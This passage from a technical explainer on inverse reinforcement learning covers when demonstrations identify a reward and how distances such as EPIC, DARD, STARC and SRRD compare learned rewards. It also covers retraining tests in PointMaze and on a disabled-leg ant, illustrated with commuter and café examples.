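No amount of behaviour at this discount factor can separate the two rewards. Suppose the observer also watches someone with the same reward and noise but $\gamma=0.5$. For this person, 0.9 for ending in the café is equivalent to 1.8 for beginning there, so the two rewards would lead to different rates of mistakes. A perfect optimiser would head for the café under both rewards and both discount factors, so watching one would not help the observer tell the rewards apart.

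Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In other words, apart from constants, no shaping in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a shaping in the other. The policies of two maximum entropy demonstrators with a common reward then determine that reward up to an added constant.

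The café example meets the condition. Let $d$ and $\tilde d$ be the differences in $w$ and $\tilde w$ between the café and home. The equations for staying give $(1-\gamma)d=(1-\tilde\gamma)\tilde d$, and comparing them with the equations for moving gives $\gamma d=\tilde\gamma\tilde d$. Adding the two gives $d=\tilde d$, so both must be zero if the discount factors differ.

A second environment doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. If roadworks close a street that has no connection with the park, the chance of reaching the park from any state by any action doesn't change, so rewards of 0 then 10 remain equivalent to rewards of 4 then 6.

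Environments that barely differ are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the observer in the café example would have to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1.01. The method must also assume the correct discount factors. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a method that assumes the wrong one may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

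A known deadline can help distinguish rewards, as a second environment can, because the future matters less as the end approaches. If the café closes for good after the last hour, a commuter at home who is rewarded for hours that *begin* in the café has no reason to go there in that hour. One who is rewarded for hours that *end* there is about 2.5 times as likely to go as to stay at home, with $\beta=1$. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, a long enough deadline reveals the whole reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the payoff at the end is known, and the demonstrator can stay put at the start and reach every state. If every state is within $d$ moves, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is long enough.

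Inferring the reward of a perfect optimiser requires observing it in a wider variety of environments. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that suitably chosen environments can reveal a reward on states, except for its scale and an added constant. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a version of this problem in which a machine acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person. The aim is to minimise the number of surprises.

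### How fast the identifiable part can be learned

These theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses how quickly the error shrinks with the number $n$ of demonstrated trajectories, for a maximum entropy method whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Even the best weights may leave some KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's. The divergence above that minimum falls in proportion to $1/n$, whereas earlier guarantees for comparable methods gave $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing this excess to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times.

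The squared error in the weights also falls as $1/n$, but only if each error is counted in proportion to its effect on the fit to behaviour, so that errors that can't be detected from behaviour add nothing. In the errand example with three features and $\beta=1$, an error of 1 in the weight on "both visited" counts almost 5,000 times less than the same error in the weight on "bakery visited", because the commuter so rarely makes both stops. The error measured this way can therefore be small even when the estimate of how much the commuter dislikes being late is badly wrong.

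Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the policy and then use least squares to pick a single reward from all those that fit it. They prove bounds, for a limited number of observations, on how far this reward is from the one least squares would pick with perfect data. That reward need not be the demonstrator's own. They describe their choice as a representative of the compatible rewards and don't claim to remove the ambiguity.

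### Strategic identifiability in games

Sometimes an observer needs to know only enough about the reward to make a good decision. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds with Boltzmann choice. They call a reward strategically identifiable if the data are enough for the leader to choose well, even if the exact reward is unknown.

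Suppose rangers patrol one of two areas each day, and a poacher chooses where to hunt knowing how often each area is patrolled but not which one is guarded that day. One possible poacher gets a reward of 4 in an unguarded area and −2 in a guarded one, while another gets 2 and 0. If the rangers divide their days equally, each area is worth 1 on average to either poacher, so both choose at random. If the rangers always guard the same area, the first poacher chooses the other area about 400 times as often as the guarded one, and the second only about 7 times as often (with $\beta=1$). Rangers who divide their days equally therefore can't learn how well patrols deter the poacher unless they change their patrols.

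Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader keeps to a single fixed strategy, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability above one half. This holds whichever strategy the leader uses and however much data it collects. Their method instead chooses strategies that make the follower's responses informative. Its loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

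### Which differences matter

Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward:

| Difference between two rewards | Harmless if | Can matter if |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scale | the aim is to find the best policy, in any environment | the aim is to predict how often someone makes mistakes |
| Potential shaping of each transition | the discount factor and end points stay the same, in any environment | someone discounts differently, or wants to know which moments the demonstrator enjoys |
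| Redistribution over next states | the transition probabilities stay the same | an action's results become more or less likely |
| Size of the gap between best and avoided actions | the learner plans perfectly in the same environment | the best option disappears, or the learner makes mistakes |
| Reward of unreachable transitions | they stay out of reach | a new route opens |

Shaping is harmless in every environment only if the reward depends on where each action actually leads. Cao and colleagues' formula gives each action a single number, which averages the shaping over the next states in the observed environment. Suppose a flood blocks the way to the café, so anyone who sets out ends up back at home. A reward of 0.9 for hours that end in the café then gives nothing for setting out. But a table that lists 0.9 for the action "go to the café" still gives 0.9, so a learner who relies on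 it would set out in vain every hour rather than do anything worth less.

Redistribution causes a more general problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value. When only half of the buses are on time, the trip is worth −3, 1 and 5 on average under the three rewards in the bus example. If walking is worth 0, the commuter who hates being late should now walk, while the other two should still take the bus. An observer could rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the action, not its result, but in this example that means assuming that the commuter doesn't mind being late.

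## Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a constructed test, researchers know the true reward and can compare the inferred reward with it directly, without planning or training a policy on either. They need a distance that ignores harmless differences, such as a change of scale, and grows with the differences that can change behaviour.

### Why subtracting the numbers fails

The obvious way to measure the distance between two rewards is to take their difference for every option, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In the errand example, this puts the true reward 8.1 away from the zero reward and 32.5 away from five times itself, so the zero reward looks closer than an equivalent one. Opposite rewards can also look close if their values are small. A hundredth of the true reward and minus a hundredth of it are only 0.16 apart, although they rank all policies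 in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects plain numerical distance for both reasons.

Potential shaping causes the same trouble, because it can change every number in a reward and leave every preference as it was.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by replacing each reward with a standard version that is free of shaping:

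$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random and independently. Suppose shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ then falls by 1. The average reward for leaving $s$ also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. The term with $R(s',A,S')$ likewise cancels any change in the potential of $s'$, and the last term removes what remains from the potentials of the randomly drawn states.

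The café example from the previous section, with $\gamma=0.9$, had two rewards that differ only by shaping. With all states and actions equally likely, they have the same standard version:

| | Stay at home | Go to the café | Stay in the café | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the hour begins in the café | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 if the hour ends in the café | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Standard version of both | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

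The next step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a coverage distribution, which is the spread of transitions chosen for the comparison. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance,

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. The distance is therefore 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. Without the first step, the two café rewards would be 0.71 apart.

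The errand example has only one decision, so removing the shaping just subtracts a constant. With the four options weighted equally, the true reward averages −1.5, and its deviations are 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −6.5. The swapped reward has the same deviations with the first and last exchanged. The correlation between the two rewards is $-7/57\approx-0.12$, so the distance is $\sqrt{1.12/2}\approx0.75$.

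| Reward compared with the true one | Plain distance | EPIC, options weighted equally | EPIC, weighted by a noisy commuter's choices | Loss from planning with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the true reward | 32.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bakery-only | 1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Swapped | 11.3 | **0.75** | **0.09** | 0 |
| Additive | 10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Zero | 8.1 | undefined | undefined | 0 to 9 |

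The true and swapped rewards lead to the same best behaviour, one stop a day, yet with equal weights they are further apart than two uncorrelated rewards. None of the tests based on the commuter's usual behaviour could separate them.

The distance also depends heavily on the coverage distribution. In the table's fourth column, which weights each option by how often a commuter with $\beta=1$ would choose it, the bakery-only reward goes from the closest of the three wrong rewards to the furthest. This commuter makes two stops only about once in 19,000 days, so a mistake about two stops hardly affects the distance, while a mistake about the newsagent affects it a lot. If the weights came from the recorded days, which contain only single stops, the distance would be undefined, because the true reward is the same on all of those days.

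Gleave and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure in a simulated maze, using a reward that was correct except for a large bonus in a spot that agents rarely reached. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the coverage came from random movement and 0.397 when they mixed in an expert's routes. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

### The guarantee for EPIC

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies under the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the value lost under $R_A$ by following $\pi_B$ is limited by the distance:

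$$V_{R_A}(\pi_A)-V_{R_A}(\pi_B)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ expresses how well the coverage distribution fits the two policies. For every transition, $K$ times the coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. With equal weights in the errand example, $K$ is 4. With the noisy commuter's weights, it rises to about 19,000 for the additive reward, whose best policy always makes two stops, so the small distance of 0.10 guarantees nothing.

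The bound is loose even with good coverage. For the additive reward with equal weights, the bound exceeds 200, while the actual loss is 9. $K$ can reach 40,000 on a grid with 100 cells and four actions when coverage is uniform over all conceivable transitions. The bound is more useful for proving that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to 0 than for estimating the loss.

The distance itself doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the bound also applies in an environment nobody has tried yet, provided the coverage includes what the two policies would do there.

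A large distance doesn't imply a large loss, and Gleave and colleagues show that no distance measure could guarantee that it does in every environment. If each action led to a random state, all policies would do equally well under any reward that depends only on the state, even if the rewards were very different.

### Path, Cliff and PointMass

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a test of behaviour can miss. For example, two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy if every move succeeds, which is to go along the middle row. A test of the resulting behaviour would find no difference, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. The difference matters once the agent can slip. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can bring a penalty of 4, so when slips are likely the best policy is to take the top row, despite a penalty of 1. Two other rewards on the same grid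 look dissimilar but differ only by shaping and scale, so their EPIC distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues also compared EPIC with two simpler distances of their own. Episode return correlation is the Pearson distance between the total rewards of whole episodes. The other is the smallest numerical distance between $R_B$ and any reward equivalent to $R_A$, corrected for the scale of $R_B$.

In the test task, PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and another is a shaped version of it, so the distance between them should be 0. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. Episode return correlation gave a distance of 0.56, because shaping changes an episode's total reward by the potential of its starting point, and the starting points varied. The nearest-equivalent distance should also be 0 in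 theory, but it came out as 0.58 because the search for the nearest equivalent reward didn't find it. That search took 31 hours for the full set of comparisons, while a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC pairs states at random, so it includes moves that can't happen. This is harmless when the reward is a known formula, but an inferred reward is often a neural network trained only on real moves. Its output is arbitrary for an impossible move, such as a household robot jumping across the room in an instant.

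Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the moves. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, changes the first step to

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that the agent can reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it can reach from $s'$. The Pearson distance follows as before. Only the last term can still involve impossible moves. If the commuter walks from the office to the park, $S'$ might be the station and $S''$ the lake in the park, and there may be no direct way from the station to the lake. But such pairs are at least close together.

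Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions collected by taking random actions, then trained a policy on each reward to see how much true reward the policy earned.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC / DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC / DARD | Reacher: return |
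|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | 0 / 0 | 12.0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, but noise for impossible moves | **0.642** / 0 | 12.2 | **0.529** / 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labelled moves | **0.690** / 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 / 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 / 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 / 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC gave large distances to rewards that trained good policies. In Reacher, it placed the worst reward closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels. Another model, whose training data included impossible moves, had a small EPIC distance in both tasks, so these moves do seem to be the cause of the large distances. DARD ranked the rewards correctly, but two of its distances were as close as 0.050 and 0.064 even though one policy earned less than half as much as the other.

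Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because the comparison then picks up mostly noise. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is its distance from the goal. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove a bound on regret for DARD.

Skalse and colleagues add that the transformed reward is not, in general, a shaped version of the original, so it may rank policies differently. They also construct two rewards that are zero for every possible move but have a positive DARD distance. The first objection doesn't depend on the coverage, but the second requires coverage that includes impossible moves, which Wulfe and colleagues avoided by sampling moves from the simulation.

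### STARC: one environment, bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is free of both shaping and redistribution over next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

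One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and calculate

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and the values act as a potential that cancels any shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* instead takes the equivalent reward with the smallest Euclidean size. After scaling, half the Euclidean distance between two such rewards lies between 0 and 1. In the errand example, this method gives the same distances as EPIC with equal weights, and it also gives a distance for the zero reward, which is 0.5 from the true reward.

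A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For other pairs, Skalse and colleagues consider someone who uses $R_2$ to decide between any two policies, not just to find the best one. Take all pairs in which $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The worst loss is the largest amount of $R_1$ that switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can cost. They prove that in each environment there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ for which

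$$L\cdot d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\frac{\text{worst loss under }R_1}{\max_\pi V_{R_1}(\pi)-\min_\pi V_{R_1}(\pi)}\;\le\;U\cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

provided that $R_1$ doesn't rate all policies the same.

The upper bound has a short proof. Suppose the standardised rewards are so close that no policy's value differs by more than $\delta$ between them. With all values calculated from the standardised rewards,

$$V_1(\pi_1)\le V_2(\pi_1)+\delta\le V_2(\pi_2)+\delta\le V_1(\pi_2)+2\delta,$$

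so the switch costs at most $2\delta$. Undoing the scaling turns this into a share of the range. For the lower bound, one can picture the two rewards as arrows. If they point in different directions, some change of policy goes forward along one and backward along the other, and the wider the angle, the greater the possible loss.

This explains the large distance between the true and swapped rewards. Planning perfectly with the swapped reward loses nothing, but a commuter who switches from going straight home to making two stops gains 8 under the swapped reward and loses 8 under the true one, out of a range of 9.

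Any two distances with bounds of this kind differ by at most constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to the problem. The factors can still matter in practice, because two such distances may rank the same pair of inferred rewards differently.

*STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards on 49,152 pairs, in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC when all three measured size by squares. Measuring size by absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The test counted only the regret of optimal policies, which is the kind EPIC's bound covers, but it compared each pair in a single known environment, which suits STARC.

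Estimates in large environments are much rougher. In a version of Reacher, on a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The order is right, but nobody could tell from 0.90 that the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values.

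### The dispute over EPIC's bound

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC lacks the guarantees a distance should have. They extend its regret bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, in every environment, but object that the bound grows with $\|R_A\|_2$, the size of the numbers in the reward. They think it should depend on the difference in value between the best and worst policies. If that difference is 1, a loss of 1 is the largest possible, however large the individual rewards are.

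In the bus example from the previous section, a commuter chooses between walking, which is worth 0, and taking a bus that may be late. The EPIC distances give equal weight to walking, an on-time bus and a late bus.

| Rewards for an on-time and a late bus | EPIC | STARC if 9 in 10 are on time | STARC if 5 in 10 are on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −8) and (0, 10) | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| (1000, −8990) and (1000, −9010) | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

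The top row compares the commuter who hates being late with the one who enjoys it. With the usual service they make the same choices, so the STARC distance is 0. The EPIC distance is near its maximum, which seems too high for the usual service but is appropriate when the service deteriorates, because the two people then want opposite things.

In the bottom row, the two rewards are almost identical, but with the usual service the bus is worth 1 under one of them and −1 under the other. Following the wrong reward therefore leads to the worst available result under the right one. This is the failure that concerns Skalse and colleagues, and a tiny EPIC distance does not rule it out. However, it depends on the gains and losses almost cancelling. If half of the buses are late, both rewards clearly favour walking.

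STARC suits a reward that someone will use in a known environment, or in a new one they can simulate, since the calculation can use the new environment's transitions. It is also better for proofs about what a method can learn. EPIC suits a reward that has to work in environments nobody can specify yet, if the reward is reliable for transitions that are impossible in the current environment. A neural network trained only on real transitions is often unreliable for impossible ones, and DARD is then more practical as long as the environment stays much the same.

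### Few recorded transitions

All of these distances average over many transitions, but the data may contain only a few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that only moves to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400 of them. The usual estimate of EPIC divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so each missing one counts as a reward of zero and some of the shaping remains.

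One example used eight states and 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. The standard version of a given transition's reward should be the same for every shaping. With complete data it was, but its standard deviation across shapings rose to 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, averages over groups of states that follow one another in the data. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward of moves from $X$ to $Y$, with actions drawn at random. The standard version is then

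$$\begin{aligned}
C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &- \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma\,\bar R(s',S_1) - \gamma\,\bar R(S_3,S_4)\\
&+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6)-\bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5)-\bar R(S_4,S_5)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ those that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains all the starting states in the data, and $S_4$ the states that follow them. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The first line resembles EPIC's formula, but the sets of states now differ, so their potentials no longer cancel. The second line adds terms that cancel them. Most of the averages use the kinds of transitions that appear in the data.

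Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about which transitions are missing, SRRD's upper limit on the remaining shaping error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error in every case, but SRRD also had the lowest error in their experiments when data were scarce. They drew samples from two equivalent rewards on 20 by 20 grids and checked how close each distance came to 0. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping. Because the correct distance was always 0, this test doesn't measure whether SRRD also distinguishes rewards that aren't equivalent.

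The comparison excludes STARC because STARC needs a policy's values, and calculating them can take about as much computation as training a policy. Skalse and colleagues consider this a small burden because any fixed policy will do and the policy never has to be improved.

### When there are only demonstrations

Every distance in this section needs a second reward, and an observer of real people doesn't have the true one. One substitute is a proxy. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark could pay once for a large amount of human data, fit a careful reward $R_P$ to it, and let others compare their results with that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so

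$$D(\hat R,R)\le D(\hat R,R_P)+D(R_P,R).$$

If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and an inferred reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the inferred reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Justifying the 0.05 is difficult because it requires some access to the true reward, such as answers to a limited number of questions about it.

Without a proxy, an observer can infer rewards by several methods or from several data sets and see which results lie close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weak evidence, however, if the methods share an assumption. In the errand example, methods that record only the two visits will all agree on a reward that adds up a value for each visit, which cannot express the commuter's dislike of making both stops.

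Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between rewards to tell demonstrators apart. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and classified each new reward by its nearest neighbours. Their tests covered seven settings, from grids to hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With rewards from AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, SRRD identified the source of 91.8% of demonstrations in the robot data and 63.3% in the hospital data. A correlation without any correction identified 85.9% and 56.5%. An inferred reward that identifies its demonstrator reflects something stable about them, but it could still be wrong about what they want if the error is consistent.

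A distance can also measure how much the demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward. Skalse and Abate define the diameter of a set of rewards as the largest distance between any two rewards in it, and apply it to all the rewards that fit the same behaviour, without needing to know the true reward. If the commuter is a perfect optimiser, the diameter in the errand example is about 0.82. The two rewards furthest apart each rate one avoided option as highly as a single stop and the other avoided option lower. If the commuter follows Boltzmann choice with a known $\beta$, and the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, the STARC diameter is 0.

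The smallest distance an observer can achieve depends on the demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time, the observer can choose almost as well as the person does by rewarding whatever the person did last. But for every method of inference, there is some such person for whom the average numerical error in the inferred reward does not shrink however long the observer watches.

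## Testing the reward by retraining, new environments and ranking

Methods such as AIRL train a reward and a policy side by side. The final reward may not be able to teach everything the policy can do, because the policy learned from a long series of changing rewards and only the last one is left when training ends. In the errand example, Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives the newsagent an infinite reward when the current learner always visits the bakery. That pushes this learner in the right direction, but a new learner trained on the reward frozen at that moment would never buy bread.

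### Training a fresh policy

To test the reward alone, researchers keep it fixed, train a new policy on it from scratch and observe that policy's behaviour. In a constructed test where the true reward is known, they can also measure the new policy's true return. Gleave and colleagues point out that good and bad results can both mislead.

A bad result from retraining is a false negative if the inferred reward is right but the training algorithm failed to optimise it. This can happen when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, because an untrained policy gets no signal about which way to go. A shaped version of the same reward can provide that signal. If the true reward is known, training another policy on it with the same algorithm serves as a control. If it isn't, a partial check is to compare how much *inferred* reward the retrained policy and the demonstrator's trajectories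 collect. If the policy collects less, training has failed, since the demonstrations show that better behaviour under that reward exists. If it collects more and still does the task badly, the reward is wrong.

A wrong reward can still produce good behaviour in the test environment, which makes the good result a false positive. In Gleave and colleagues' example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

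Retraining is also slow. In the PointMass task, one policy took about 16 minutes to train, so testing five rewards with three runs each takes about four hours, compared with 17 seconds for the rough version of EPIC.

### The PointMaze experiment

In PointMaze, an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for this task. They fitted one to the true rewards of individual moves and another to comparisons between short sequences of moves. They learned the other two with AIRL, using 100,000 steps of demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other also depends on the action.

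They then froze each reward and trained new policies on it, nine times in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. A policy made for the original maze runs straight into the moved wall. The table gives average true returns, where values closer to zero are better. It also gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, with coverage from random movement, an expert's routes and a mixture of the two. Gleave and colleagues wrote the last reward, Mirage, by hand.

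| Reward | EPIC distance: random / expert / mixture | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.0001 in all three | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labelled moves | 0.036 / 0.034 / 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 / 0.100 / 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 / 0.520 / 0.404 | **−5.43** | **−27.3** | −22.7 |
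| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 / 0.930 / 0.894 | **−5.05** | **−30.7** | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 / **< 0.0001** / 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same AIRL rewards failed, even in the original maze. A reader who saw only the returns of the original AIRL policies would have concluded that both rewards were fine.

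The training algorithm probably didn't cause the failure, because it succeeded with the true reward and with the two rewards learned from labels and comparisons. Chance is also an unlikely cause, since the uncertainty in the −27.3 is below 1%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the moves the original policy made but wrong for the moves a new policy makes while learning. Adversarial training could explain this, because the discriminator compares the demonstrations with the current policy's behaviour. Once that policy has stopped making early mistakes, training no longer keeps the reward for those mistakes accurate.

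However, the nine runs test only one learned reward per method. AIRL's results varied so much that Gleave and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. This selection favours AIRL and requires knowing the true reward.

With the wall moved, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored higher under the true reward than policies trained on the true reward itself, by more than the statistical uncertainty. Since no policy can score above the optimum, the policies trained on the true reward must have fallen at least 1.5 short of it. A difference of a point or two in a retraining test may therefore reflect how easy a reward is to learn from, but the AIRL rewards failed by far more than that.

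### A planted error

Mirage is the reward from the previous section with a bonus added in a rarely visited spot on the far side of the wall. The bonus is larger than the reward at the goal. When coverage comes from the expert alone, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward is as small as that between the true reward and itself.

The new policies did badly on Mirage, presumably because they found the spot and stayed there. Training searches for high rewards, so it can uncover an error that passive sampling misses, but it isn't guaranteed to. Gleave and colleagues warn that any test that only queries a reward, including retraining, is informative only about the transitions it visits. If the agent had explored too little to find the spot, it would have learned to reach the goal, and Mirage would have passed the test.

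Gleave and colleagues also tested deliberately bad coverage, in one case by confining random movement to a small square that didn't contain the goal. The reward learned from labelled moves, which trains near-expert policies, was then 0.705 from the true reward. The AIRL reward on states and actions was closer, at 0.558, and Mirage was 0.00003 away.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

The moved-wall test comes from Fu and colleagues, who reported much better results for AIRL. They also trained a four-legged "ant" robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they learned the reward with the original maze or body, then used that reward to train a new policy after the change. They averaged the returns over five runs.

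| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, states only | **−8.82** | **130.3** |
| AIRL, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial imitation policy, reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The damaged ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the original ant had run sideways. Copying the demonstrated movements could not have produced this gait, so the reward must contain some information about the goal of moving forwards. The damaged ant's return was still less than half of what the true reward achieved.

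Restricting a reward to states isn't enough. Fu and colleagues applied the same restriction to an earlier adversarial method, which compares whole trajectories, and it scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. They found that it learned poor rewards even for the original tasks.

The state-only AIRL reward scored −8.82 in Fu and colleagues' moved-wall test and −22.7 in Gleave and colleagues'. The second team used a different implementation, with mostly default settings and another training algorithm, and neither paper isolates the cause of the difference. In the second experiment the reward also failed in the maze where it was learned, so moving the wall can't have caused the failure. These results apply to particular learned rewards, so it would be risky to judge AIRL as a whole by them.

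Anyone choosing between the two kinds of AIRL reward by imitation scores would have picked the more flexible state-action reward, which did far worse than the state-only reward in both tests with a changed environment. Fu and colleagues compared the two on a running robot called HalfCheetah, without changing the environment. The policy trained alongside the state-action reward had a return of 1,839.8, and the one trained alongside the state-only reward had 891.9. The demonstrator's return was 1,811.2.

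### Each change tests different comparisons

A new environment tests a reward only if the best choice there depends on a comparison that didn't matter before. Suppose the two shops in the errand example now require anyone who buys at one to stop at the other too. The commuter can then make both stops or neither. Someone who plans with the swapped reward makes both and loses 8 under the true reward. The table compares this change with closing either shop.

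| Inferred reward | Loss with all four options | Bakery closed | Newsagent closed | Only both stops or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| Bakery-only | 0 | **0 to 1** | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | **9** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Zero | 0 to 9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 8 |

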